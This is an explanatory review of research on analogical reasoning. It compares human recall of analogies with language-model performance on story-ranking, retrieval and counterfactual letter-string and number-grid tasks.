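Suppose four of the 20 stories are right and a model ranks them first, second, fifth and sixth. Its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5 + 4/6) / 4, or about 0.82. A perfect ranking scores 1. The final figure is the mean over all the base stories. McGovern and colleagues also report pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model ranked the right story higher in a pair of one right and one wrong story. Random ranking would give 50%.

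| Model | Mean average precision | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 49% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 45% |

The small Llama models did no better than chance. This may be partly because they had to score 20 stories at once, but probes (small classifiers trained on the internal activity of the 1-billion-parameter model) also reached only about 0.35.

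The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 supersede the 2023 finding that even GPT-4 did worse than chance on far analogies. GPT-4 chose the right story in 68% of ARN items on average, compared with 96% for people. The closest equivalent in the new test is pairwise accuracy, and 89% is much nearer to the human figure, although ranking 20 stories is a different task from choosing between two. The stories and their proverbs had been public for several years, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

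It is less clear how much resemblance still hurts such models' performance, because each set of 20 mixes near and far stories among both the right and the wrong answers. In the example above, suppose that two of the four right stories are near and two are far. The model scores 0.82 if the near analogies come first and second, two look-alikes come next, and the far analogies come fifth and sixth. It also scores 0.82 if the far analogies come first and second and the near ones come fifth and sixth. Resemblance may explain the errors in the first case but not in the second.

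The pairwise figure puts a rough limit on how much surface similarity lowers GPT-5.2's accuracy. If near and far stories were equally common among both the right and the wrong answers, a quarter of the pairs would compare a far analogy with a near distractor. Even if GPT-5.2 made all its errors on those pairs, it would still have ranked 57% of them correctly, almost twice GPT-4's 29%. The drop in accuracy could then be at most 43 points, compared with GPT-4's 65.

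But McGovern and colleagues do not report the proportions, and the limit would not hold if near distractors were rare. Scoring the four kinds of pair separately would directly measure how much surface similarity lowers performance.

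## Does surface similarity take over when an analogy must be recalled?

When people or models compare two stories in an experiment, they already have both stories in front of them. Outside an experiment, a person with a new problem has to recall a useful case without help, and that case may look nothing like the problem. In the hawk experiments, similar objects were far better reminders of an earlier story than matching plots were. Psychologists disagree about whether memory generally works this way or whether the result came from unfamiliar stories and artificial tasks.

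### The radiation problem

In the radiation problem, a doctor must use rays to destroy a tumour without harming healthy tissue. Without help, only about 10% of people think of aiming several weak rays so that they meet at the tumour.

In 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read the story about the general who attacks a fortress along several roads, then gave them this problem. About 30% solved it. When the experimenters told people to think about the story, the figure rose to about 75% by some accounts, and to between 80% and 90% according to *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994).

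People who needed the hint had remembered the story well enough to map the roads onto the rays, but the tumour had not reminded them of the fortress. Psychologists call this difference between recalling an analogy and using it the retrieval gap.

### How MAC/FAC searches memory

MAC/FAC, the program that reproduced the recall results for the hawk stories, explains the gap by separating memory search from case comparison. SME, the program that aligns two cases, builds a network of possible pairings for each comparison. Forbus and colleagues consider this plausible for a handful of memories but not for everything a person remembers. MAC/FAC therefore starts by comparing predicate counts, which takes little computation (the MAC stage), and then uses SME to align only the best-scoring memories (the FAC stage).

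The program stores the counts for each memory as a content vector. It scales every vector to length 1 so that long descriptions have no advantage. The dot product of two vectors then equals their cosine similarity. Both stages keep the best match and any others that score within 10% of it.

Forbus and colleagues give content vectors for the solar system and the atom. Their dot product is 14 before scaling, and their cosine similarity is 14 / √(24 × 17), or about 0.69. More than half of the 14 comes from each description mentioning two objects and two masses.

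A smaller example shows why the MAC stage favours surface matches. Suppose someone reads the story of Karla the hawk and has two of its variants in memory, the one about the eagle killed by her own feathers and the one about the country that sells computers to its attacker. The counts below are invented.

| Predicates | New story: Karla | Surface match: eagle | Analogy: country |
|---|---|---|---|
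| BIRD, FEATHERED, HUNTER, WOODEN | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| COUNTRY, WARLIKE, COMPUTER, METALLIC | 0 | 0 | 1 each |
| ATTACK, GIVE, PROMISE | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| CAUSE | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each vector has a squared length of 4 + 3 + 4 = 11. The surface match shares every count with the new story, so its score is 11/11 = 1. The analogy shares only the events and causes, so its score is (3 + 4)/11 = 0.64. Only memories that score at least 0.9 go on to the FAC stage, so SME never compares the analogy's plot with Karla's. The surface match scores 1 despite its different plot because the vector counts two causes without recording what they connect.

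An analogy can still be recalled if nothing in memory looks more like the new case. When Forbus and colleagues removed the literal matches from the program's memory, it retrieved the analogies for five of the nine base stories, more than twice as many as when the literal matches were present. This makes occasional insights possible, as when a chemist sees the periodic table and thinks of musical octaves.

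How strongly the program prefers look-alikes depends on how many attributes a description contains. Forbus and colleagues gave it a description of the Karla story with more than 20 attributes, including several that describe the deer the hunter shoots instead. With fewer attributes, the country story would have scored closer to the eagle story. The program's success therefore supports a search that takes little computation, followed by structural comparison, but it doesn't establish how much surface detail people store.

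### Do people recall distant analogies in everyday life?

Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar argued in 2000 that laboratory tasks had made people look worse at recalling analogies than they are. They asked participants to imagine that a non-profit organisation had hired them to persuade the public and the government that a political strategy was right or wrong. *Bridging the “retrieval gap”* (Raynal, Clément and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants produced analogies mainly from outside politics and economics. Dunbar's explanation was that people take in the structure of events more deeply when they have goals of their own than when they passively read an experimenter's stories.

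But participants may have invented their analogies rather than recalled them. Someone can compare a budget to a leaking boat without remembering a particular boat. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino addressed this in 2015 by using popular films that their participants had already seen. Participants read a situation analogous to part of a film and had to support an argument about it with an analogy. Gentner reports that 70% used the film when it had surface similarities to the situation, compared with 30% when it did not.

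In both conditions, the film had the same structure as the situation. The experiment therefore shows that surface similarity helps people recall an analogy, but not that it matters more than structure. To test that, people would need to have two memories they could recall, one that resembles the new case only on the surface and one that shares only its structure.

Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020), in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, tested this competition in three experiments and found that people recalled structural matches more often than surface matches. They also objected that the surface matches in the hawk stories share some structure. Karla and the eagle both give an attacker feathers in return for a promise of safety, and the stories diverge only when the attacker breaks his promise. This shared structure might explain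 some of the recall that Gentner and colleagues attributed to similar objects.

In one of the new stories, a pizza seller gives a newly arrived rival generous advice about his dough, and the grateful rival moves his truck elsewhere. Participants had earlier read a story with the same plot about two girls who like the same boy, and another story about two pizza makers in Italian costume who later put on German costume to sell sausages. Participants recalled the stories with matching structure about 80% of the time, nearly four times as often as those with matching surface details.

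### Which kinds of surface similarity compete with structure?

The sausage sellers have little in common with the pizza rivals except pizza, whereas the surface matches in the hawk stories also shared events, such as an attack and a promise. Trench, Tavernini and colleagues (2020), in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, tested whether this difference mattered. They also made the number of shared surface features comparable to the number of shared relations in the analogy.

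In one of the stories, a tennis player boasts about his beautiful girlfriend until an irritated friend invites her to a party and starts dating her. The analogy is about a scientist who boasts about his theory until an irritated student steals it. In one kind of surface match, a footballer's wife leaves him for a teammate she went to a party with, and he consoles himself by boasting that he was once married to her. The objects and events are similar, but here the loss causes the boasting. Another kind of surface match keeps only the similar objects. A second experiment used the same stories but replaced the analogies with more distant ones. The scientist story was replaced by one about a wealthy family whose neighbours resent seeing the family enjoy its private playground, so they use it while the family is away.

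Minervino and Trench (2022), in *Structural vs. Superficial Similarity During Unprompted Analogical Retrieval*, raised another objection. Raynal and colleagues had given people only six to eight stories to remember, few enough to check one by one, whereas searching a lifetime of memories is much harder. Minervino and Trench therefore returned to films. They wrote a story about geologists who reproduce the earthquakes of one of Saturn's moons in the Arizona desert, until the vibrations escape the barrier during a safety inspection and the authorities cancel the project. The story has the same structure as *Jurassic Park*, in which dinosaurs escape during an inspection. Its surface details include an earthquake and a rescue firefighter in a helicopter, as in *San Andreas*, whose plot is unrelated.

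Participants listed any films the story had brought to mind, then answered questions about both plots. The main comparison included only the 50 people whose answers showed they knew both films. Another experiment did the same with public events in Argentina. The table gives the results of the competitions.

| Experiment | What the surface match shared | Analogy recalled | Surface match recalled |
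|---|---|---|---|
| Raynal and colleagues, stories | Objects | About 80% | About 20% |
| Trench and colleagues, stories | Objects | 76% | 59% |
| Trench and colleagues, more distant analogies | Objects | 71% | 72% |
| Trench and colleagues, stories | Objects and events | 53% | 96% |
| Trench and colleagues, more distant analogies | Objects and events | 28% | 97% |
| Minervino and Trench, films | Isolated objects and events | 14% | 52% |
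| Minervino and Trench, public events | Isolated objects and events | 5.8% | 38.5% |

Surface matches were recalled significantly more often than the analogies every time they shared both objects and events, but never when they shared only objects. Matches with similar events also seemed to block the analogies, which people recalled 53% of the time alongside such a match and 76% alongside an objects-only match. MAC/FAC would lead one to expect this, since shared events raise a memory's score as much as shared attributes do, and a higher best score raises the cut-off for the other memories.

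In *The role of surface and structural similarities* (2024), Raynal, Clément and Sander replied that these surface matches still shared some structure with the new stories. In one set, for example, both stories are about someone short of money who needs to pay for a repair. This reply is probably partly right, but it makes their position hard to test. Two stories with similar objects and events nearly always share some structure at some level of description, so almost any recall of a surface match could count as structural.

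Their other, more promising reply is that few people have a ready-made idea of "reproducing a dangerous natural phenomenon", so they may never have stored *Jurassic Park* in those terms. Recall may be different when the structure is familiar. In the same article, they report that structure also outweighed surface similarity with video clips of everyday scenes, such as a party guest who finds a hair on her cake and passes it to someone else so that she can take the last clean piece.

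### Everyday memories

In a 2026 study, Raynal and colleagues asked people for their own memories. In one experiment, 133 students in Geneva read five short anecdotes, including one about someone who resolves to exercise every day and gives up after three days, and reported any memories that came to mind. In another, 81 different students read anecdotes with the same structures but less usual settings. For example, the abandoned resolution was to knit every day.

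| What the memory shared with the anecdote | Usual settings | Unusual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Full structure and surface | 319 | 24 |
| Full structure only | 59 | 211 |
| Surface only | 15 | 16 |
| Partial structure, with or without surface | 108 | 57 |
| Neither | 1 | 3 |
| All memories | 502 | 311 |

When anecdotes had usual settings, most memories resembled them in both surface and structure, so we can't tell which similarity brought those memories to mind. Memories that shared only structure outnumbered those that shared only surface by 13 to 1 when the settings were unusual. People can evidently recall events that look very different on the surface, at least when an anecdote is about a sentence long and expresses a familiar idea.

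The experiment doesn't show how many memories of each kind people had. Most students have probably abandoned several resolutions, but many may have few memories of knitting, a possibility Raynal and colleagues acknowledge. Minervino and Trench did check that people knew both films, and they found the opposite result. But their plots were also less familiar as types of event, so either difference could explain why the two studies disagree.

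### Categories and expertise

In 2025, Lucas Raynal and Emmanuel Sander, the Geneva psychologists behind several of these studies, proposed a way to reconcile the evidence. Their university's press release, *Content or form?* (AlphaGalileo), describes their review of around a hundred studies from the past fifty years. They concluded that people tend to recall by structure when they can place a situation in a familiar category, such as excuses or superstitions, and by surface otherwise. The release calls this "the end of a debate", but Raynal and Sander are on one side of that debate, and their account doesn't easily explain the results for public events. Politicians who break their own rules are surely a familiar category, yet only 5.8% of people who knew of both events recalled the one with that structure.

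Raynal and colleagues suggest adding such categories to MAC/FAC, in a step before its search. The invented counts for the hawk stories show how this could help if a reader thinks of Karla's story and the country's story as peace deals, and the eagle's story as a betrayal. Each description gains one category and keeps only one of its four attributes, so its squared length is 1 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 9. The eagle story shares an attribute, the events and the causes with Karla's, so it scores 8/9. The country story shares the events, the causes and the category, and also scores 8/9. Both now reach the FAC stage, where SME can rate the analogy higher. But this works only if the reader used the same category when storing the old story, perhaps years earlier.

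*Retrieval of Analogous Events Belonging to the Same Schema-Governed Category* gives categories a still larger role. In its experiments, people were more likely to recall events from the same category as the new one and, within that category, events that resembled the new one on the category's most important dimensions. The study describes category membership as a coarse filter and similarity as a finer one. MAC/FAC, by contrast, first narrows the candidates by comparing content, and SME then compares structure.

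Categories may also explain why experts are better at recalling distant analogies in their own subjects. In one experiment that Raynal and colleagues describe, a passage about melting ice and rising temperatures more often reminded people of an unrelated passage about the environment than of one about a microphone and a loudspeaker. The ice and microphone passages both describe a positive feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Someone who knows that term can store both under it. Gentner suggests that learning a subject's technical terms helps experts form such categories.

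Experts differ from novices in many other ways, so comparing the two groups can't show that categories are responsible. Training studies test this more directly. In one, people studied several problems with the same principle, learned a name for it and practised applying it. They became better at recalling these problems when they met new ones that looked different.

### Three ways for a language model to find an analogy

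Researchers sometimes use "retrieval" to describe a language model looking for an analogy among stories in its prompt, a separate program searching a database for one, or the model drawing on what it learned in training. Success at one of these doesn't imply success at the others.

When the stories are in the prompt, the model can use the exact text of every candidate, like a person with all the stories open on a desk. Both may overlook something in a long text, but neither has to recall a story from memory.

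Database search is more like the MAC stage. A program stores an embedding for each passage and returns the passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. Embeddings contain more information than counts of predicates, but in the proverb stories that Sourati and colleagues tested, this kind of comparison almost never ranked an analogy with a different surface above a look-alike. A developer can have a language model compare the passages that the search returns, much as SME compares the candidates that MAC selects. But if the search returns only look-alikes, even a perfect comparison can't recover the missing analogy. Petersen and colleagues argue more generally that research on language processing should pay more attention to relations and rely less on similarity between entities.

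Drawing on training is the closest of the three to human recall. The model is given only the new case, so any analogy it finds must come from material it learned earlier for other reasons. The comparison is loose because training adjusts parameters shared by everything the model learns and does not store each story separately. Drawing on training is also the hardest of the three to test, since researchers seldom know which cases a model has learned.

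### Choosing from a bank of stories

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 340 short stories for *AnaloBench*, which tests the first of these tasks, choosing from the prompt. The stories form 47 groups, and all the stories in a group are analogous to one another. For example, "You can't pour from an empty cup" goes with "A fallen tree cannot provide shade." The writers avoided topics and words from the original sentence so that shared wording wouldn't give the answer away. GPT-4 then expanded each story into versions of about 10 and 30 sentences.

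In the easier task, a model or person chose the best analogy from four stories, where guessing would give 25%.

| Responder | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion parameters | 71.8% | 51.2% | 31.5% |
| Claude 2 | 68.2% | 30.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3% | 46.4% | 30.8% |

Longer stories contain more surface detail, which could have distracted the models. But people's accuracy also fell by more than 20 points, so expanding the stories may have made some of the analogies less clear. GPT-4 did about as well on stories that Claude had expanded, so it is unlikely to have benefited from writing the others itself.

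In the harder task, the model had to list the ten stories, from a bank of 200, that were most analogous to a new one. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly better than chance with one-sentence stories, but with longer stories, both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 were close to random. Ye and colleagues suggest that models lack something people use to recall relevant experiences, but they did not test people on this task because it would have required too much reading.

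The bank of 30-sentence stories was also about 110,000 tokens long, compared with 4,000 for the one-sentence bank. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore have failed because it had difficulty with long prompts. Its failure also doesn't show that resemblance misled it, because the wrong answers were stories from other groups, which Ye and colleagues didn't choose to look like the new story. These models date from 2023. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have since done well at ranking stories, but in a much smaller set of 20.

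### Business problems with two possible analogies

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, a study published in *Strategy Science*, is closer to Gick and Holyoak's experiment. It tested 199 business students in France and eight models released between 2023 and 2025. The models ranged from GPT-4 to reasoning models such as o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering.

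Each participant first read and summarised two stories, one about the radiation treatment and one about dolphins. The dolphin story illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. Participants then tried to solve either a factory's supply problem, which called for the radiation solution, or a personnel problem that involved survivorship bias. Some received a hint that they could use one of the stories, without being told which. The models did the same task, with 16 fresh trials for each problem with and without the hint.

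The researchers measured how often respondents who had the right story available said they had used it (the hit rate) and the share of claimed uses that involved the right story (precision). Without a hint, 16 of the 107 students said they had used the right story and four said they had used the wrong one. The models' hit rates were near zero, except for Gemma 3's, which was 100%. Most models therefore did not report using a story that was still in their prompt until the instructions pointed to it.

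The hint raised the models' hit rates to 100%, while the students' were between 20% and 40%. The researchers conclude that models are better at retrieving analogies and people are better at judging them. The evidence for better retrieval is weak, because the hint had already directed the models to two stories, and a model that reported using both every time would also have a hit rate of 100%. The researchers suspect that the models treated the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy, whether or not it fitted.

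Solution rates are more informative than claims to have used a story. With a hint, students solved the factory problem 8.7% of the time and the personnel problem 37% of the time. Reasoning models solved them between 60% and 100% of the time. In a 1983 experiment by Gick and Holyoak that used only one story, 50% of people solved the radiation problem with a hint. The competing story may have made the newer task harder for students, but the problems were also different.

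The models' mistakes provide the most direct evidence about surface similarity. The researchers examined 82 cases in which a model had applied the wrong story after a hint. Some of these errors relied on surface similarity, as when the "targeted beams" of the radiation story led to "targeted training programs" for staff. Reasoning models more often transferred a relation that didn't fit. For example, they inferred that because the doctor splits one strong ray into several weak ones, the company should replace a single training programme with a different one for each department. This analogy is coherent but misses the survivorship bias. At least half of the reasoning models' errors were of this kind, so a model can follow relations and still choose the wrong analogy.

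### Examples that models write for themselves

Some prompts ask a model to recall and solve relevant problems before solving a new one. In 2024, Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues found that this could work better than giving the model examples written by people. This method looks like analogical recall from training, since the prompt contains no earlier problems to choose from.

*Relevant or Random* (2024) tested whether the examples helped because they were relevant. The researchers also asked models to produce random examples, and these worked as well as relevant ones or better on a range of reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, random examples about biology improved performance by 4%. Performance depended most on whether the examples were correct.

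If unrelated examples help as much as relevant ones, the improvement isn't evidence that the model transferred a solution from an analogous case. Working through any problem correctly may lead a model to answer the next one more carefully. The result also doesn't show that models can't use analogies, since they may not need one for school mathematics. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

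The objection to Blanchette and Dunbar's experiment applies here too, because a model that writes a relevant example may have made it up to suit the request. Minervino and Trench's method would be a better test. A researcher could quiz a model on the plots of two films, then start a new conversation with a story that shares its structure with one film and its surface with the other, and ask which films the story brings to mind. The model would have to recall the films from training, and the quiz would confirm that it had learned both plots. The story would have to be new, because the published study, which discusses the Arizona earthquakes and *Jurassic Park*, may be in the model's training data.

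## Do models keep a rule when its familiar symbols are changed?

Researchers can seldom rule out that a story's plot, or something close to it, was in a model's training data. This problem is easier to handle with letter puzzles, because a researcher can keep a puzzle's rule and change the alphabet it applies to. A model should still find the answer if it has learned the rule, but not if it has only learned which letters usually follow which.

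### One puzzle in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in the 1980s to study analogy using puzzles that require very little knowledge of the world. In a typical puzzle, abcd changes to abce, and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, took away the help of a familiar order by shuffling the alphabet:

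xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The same puzzle then looks like this:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Reordered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example, before | a b c d | x y l k |
| Example, after | a b c e | x y l w |
| String to change | i j k l | t n j r |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

Each letter on the right has the same position in its alphabet as the letter beside it on the left, so the two puzzles have the same relations. For example, l and r are both twelfth, and m and q are both thirteenth. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet, where s follows r, would answer tnjs.

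Reordering the alphabet removes familiarity, but it also requires the solver to look letters up in a list instead of reciting them, and the usual order can still lead to wrong answers. An "alphabet" of symbols such as @ and % avoids the second problem because symbols have no usual order. Neither version includes a wrong answer that matches only on the surface, so a fall in accuracy shows dependence on familiar material rather than on surface similarity.

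### GPT-3 and the students

In the same study as the hawk stories, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 and 57 students letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. The puzzles used six kinds of change: adding the next letter to a sequence, replacing a letter with the one after it in the alphabet, replacing a letter with the one before it, deleting a repeated letter, repairing a broken sequence and sorting a jumbled one. Harder puzzles also changed the form of the second string. For example, if abcd becomes abce, then iijjkkll should become iijjkkmm, which requires the solver to treat each pair of letters as one.

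GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', mainly because it did better on puzzles with no added step like this. The kinds of puzzle that students found hard tended to be hard for GPT-3 too (r = 0.70). In another version, the second string consisted of words. For example, if abc becomes abd, then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". GPT-3 also did well on these, though less evenly, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had an abstract idea of one thing coming after another.

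That conclusion depends on the puzzles being new to GPT-3. As Hodel and West point out, Webb and colleagues acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss letter-string puzzles. GPT-3 might also have had plenty of practice with the ordinary alphabet, even if it had never seen any of the puzzles.

### What happened when the alphabet changed

Hodel and West tested GPT-3 and 121 students with their shuffled alphabet. They also moved letters on by two places instead of one. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of puzzle, while the students did about as well as on the original puzzles. The original study's first author, who saw some of the new puzzles before people were tested, had expected people to find them much harder too.

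GPT-3 stayed near its original level on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting. Hodel and West suggest this is because the answer uses only letters already in the string, so the solver never has to find a new one in the alphabet.

The main test changed the alphabet and the size of the step together, so it doesn't separate their effects. When only the step was larger, GPT-3's accuracy also fell on every kind of puzzle except deleting a repeated letter. When only the alphabet changed, GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every kind except moving a letter backwards. Hodel and West take this as evidence that GPT-3 could process the new alphabet, but the 30% threshold is low, since a model could lose more than half its accuracy and still meet it.

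Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets of each kind, and also made alphabets of symbols. They tested three GPT models and 263 people, who each solved 14 puzzles. The results below are averages over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

| Added steps | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
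| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' fell, most of all with symbols. Added steps blurred this contrast. People did poorly on the hardest puzzles even in the ordinary alphabet, so they had little accuracy left to lose, and symbols lowered their scores too once a puzzle had one added step. (GPT-3's score for one added step leaves out the symbol puzzles, which makes it look better than it should.)

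Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking them which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter every time. It named the previous letter 97% of the time when the puzzle had moved one of the letters involved, and every time with symbols. GPT-3 was less accurate, naming the next letter 82% of the time after such a move. So at least GPT-4's low scores can't come from a failure to read the list or to understand the word "next".

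### Number grids

Webb and colleagues had also written a task they could be sure was new, called digit matrices. Each is a three-by-three grid with the last cell blank. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. Other grids repeat a digit, rearrange the same three digits in each row, or combine the contents of two cells in a third. GPT-3 did better than a group of 40 students. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times theirs when it wrote the answer and 6.27 times theirs when it chose from a list.

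Lewis and Mitchell altered this task in two ways. One version replaced the digits with symbols, and the other put the blank in a random cell. They tested 301 people on ten grids each.

| Responder | Original grids | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference to the models' scores, but moving the blank lowered them by about 33 points. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine cases, so it had not misread the grid. A likely reason for the drop, which Lewis and Mitchell did not test, is that language models continue text from left to right. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next item in the text, but a blank in the first row depends on cells that come after it.

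The symbol grids could not include rules in which digits rise or fall, because symbols have no order. This may be why the grids were so easy. The models could keep track of which symbol went where and, unlike in the letter puzzles, never had to use a new ordering.

### The reply: GPT-4 can't count

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued instead that a model could reason well by analogy and still score low. They argued that a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to convert letters into positions by counting along a list, and language models were known to count badly.

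To test this, they gave Hodel and West's alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One puzzle changed qahv to qahm and asked for the same change to kwbf. GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up each letter's position in the alphabet, counting from zero. The positions were 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter had moved forward two places, did the same to kwbf and correctly answered kwbt. Nobody had told it to use code or mentioned that positions mattered.

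With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58%), which was not significantly different from the accuracy of 196 people on the same kinds of puzzle. Without code, it solved only 21.7%. When the researchers told the code-writing version not to run code, its accuracy was 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), the journal version of the reply, adds that asking GPT-4 to reason in words before answering helped only a little. It also reports a direct test of counting, in which GPT-4 had to say how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet. The distance was never more than two places, but GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the possible distances at random.

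The version of GPT-4 in these tests was trained on data up to December 2023, after Hodel and West had published their puzzles, so it may have seen them. Webb and colleagues therefore repeated the code experiment with a second shuffled alphabet of their own. GPT-4's accuracy was nearly the same, which memory of the published puzzles can't explain.

Most of GPT-4's 50 errors with code came from two kinds of puzzle. It failed all 20 that involved repairing a sequence and 14 of the 20 that involved sorting. Of the 50 errors, 23 followed another valid rule, a similar share to that in people's errors. For instance, if xklyw becomes xylkw, the solver may think the letters went into alphabetical order, or that the second and fourth letters changed places. Another nine errors came from puzzles that extended a sequence by two places. In these cases, GPT-4 didn't use its code to measure the gap and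 answered as if it were one.

### Is counting part of the analogy?

To solve the puzzle about tnjr, a solver has to see that k changed to w, recognise that w comes just after k in the new list, match the last letters of the two strings, and find the letter after r. Structure-mapping theory is mainly about the matching. It takes the relations within each case as given, including that w follows k, so if GPT-4 failed to recognise that relation, it failed before the matching began.

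Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that these puzzles require counting. In a reordered alphabet, a solver doesn't need to know that r is the twelfth letter to see that q comes after it. Hofstadter and Mitchell designed the original puzzles to involve no arithmetic. The objection is strong for steps of one place but weaker for Hodel and West's larger steps, where the solver at least has to notice that the rule skips a letter.

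GPT-4 seems to have been able to name the next letter but not to recognise that relation between two letters shown side by side, although the two results come from different versions of the model. The puzzle differs from a question about the next letter because the solver has to work out the relation from the letters instead of being told it.

Code avoids the difficulty by converting the letters to whole numbers, whose order is as familiar as the alphabet's. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to how people solve a strange problem by recasting it as one they know. The comparison is fair, and it is hard to explain how a model could choose a suitable conversion without a hint if it were only repeating memorised puzzles. But the conversion also restores the familiarity that shuffling the alphabet was meant to remove.

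The reply therefore rebuts the charge that GPT-4 was only reciting, but it gives less support to the original conclusion about GPT-3. A model with an abstract concept of succession should recognise it in any list it can read, and GPT-3 mostly recognised it in one particular list.

### Children, adults and a list of symbols

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) made the puzzles simple enough for children and gave them to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. The children, adults and models all solved five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then puzzles with the same rules in the Greek alphabet and in a made-up list of symbols. In that list, ! follows % and = follows ?, so if @ % becomes @ !, then { ? becomes { =.

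| Responder | Ordinary alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored well above the children with the ordinary alphabet and well below them with symbols. The children's scores didn't fall, even though neither the Greek letters nor the symbols were familiar to them as an alphabet. The models' earlier puzzles and answers stayed in their context, so they could have detected that the same rules recurred in the same order.

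Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on the puzzles was 22 points lower with the symbols than with the ordinary alphabet. This is evidence against the idea that the models did worse simply because they couldn't follow the order of the symbols. That idea fits Llama 3.1 better, which had trouble with the symbols in both tasks.

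When Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately, the models had no difficulty with rules that repeated a letter, even with symbols in place of letters, but they had trouble with rules that moved a letter backwards or forwards by two places, or backwards by one. The other studies show the same division. GPT-3 could still delete a repeated letter in Hodel and West's alphabet, and GPT-4 could still complete number grids with symbols for digits. These models could still apply a rule that depended only on which items were the same, but often failed when the rule depended on an unfamiliar order.

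The ordinary alphabet is also less familiar backwards, since people rarely recite it that way. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small models on puzzles that change a letter to the next one or the previous one, as when bcd becomes acd. Both models largely mastered the forward rule after two examples, but the backward rule was harder. After two examples of the backward rule, the Gemma model got the letter that had to change right only 23.6% of the time, though it always got the unchanged last letter right.

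Both models mostly applied the forward rule correctly after two examples, but the backward rule was harder. With two examples, the Gemma model gave the correct replacement for the letter that had to change only 23.6% of the time, although it always got the unchanged last letter right.

Stevenson and colleagues limited the models' answers to 10 tokens, so the scores show what these models could do without writing out intermediate steps. The adults and children could look back at the list for as long as they liked.

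### Mapping words onto symbols

A model might also handle unfamiliar symbols better if they were paired with familiar words that are related in the same way. Musker and colleagues tested this with puzzles that pair each word with a "drawing" made of characters. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to draw "oval". A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle, so the answer is c c. They gave one set of these puzzles to 132 students and several models, and a second set to another 62 students.

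GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B did not differ significantly from people on the basic version. But a solver could also get c c from the drawings alone, so the researchers added conditions to find out what people and models were relying on.

- **An irrelevant row.** A line such as "pillow" with A P interrupted the pattern. Accuracy fell by about 25 points for people and for all three models.
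- **Rows in a different order.** People did as well as before, but all three models did significantly worse.
- **Unrelated words.** The words became "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug", while the drawings kept their pattern. People's accuracy fell by about 15 points, Claude 3's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60.
- **No words.** People and GPT-4 matched the expected answer about 90% of the time and Claude 3 about 80%, so all of them could complete the pattern from the drawings.

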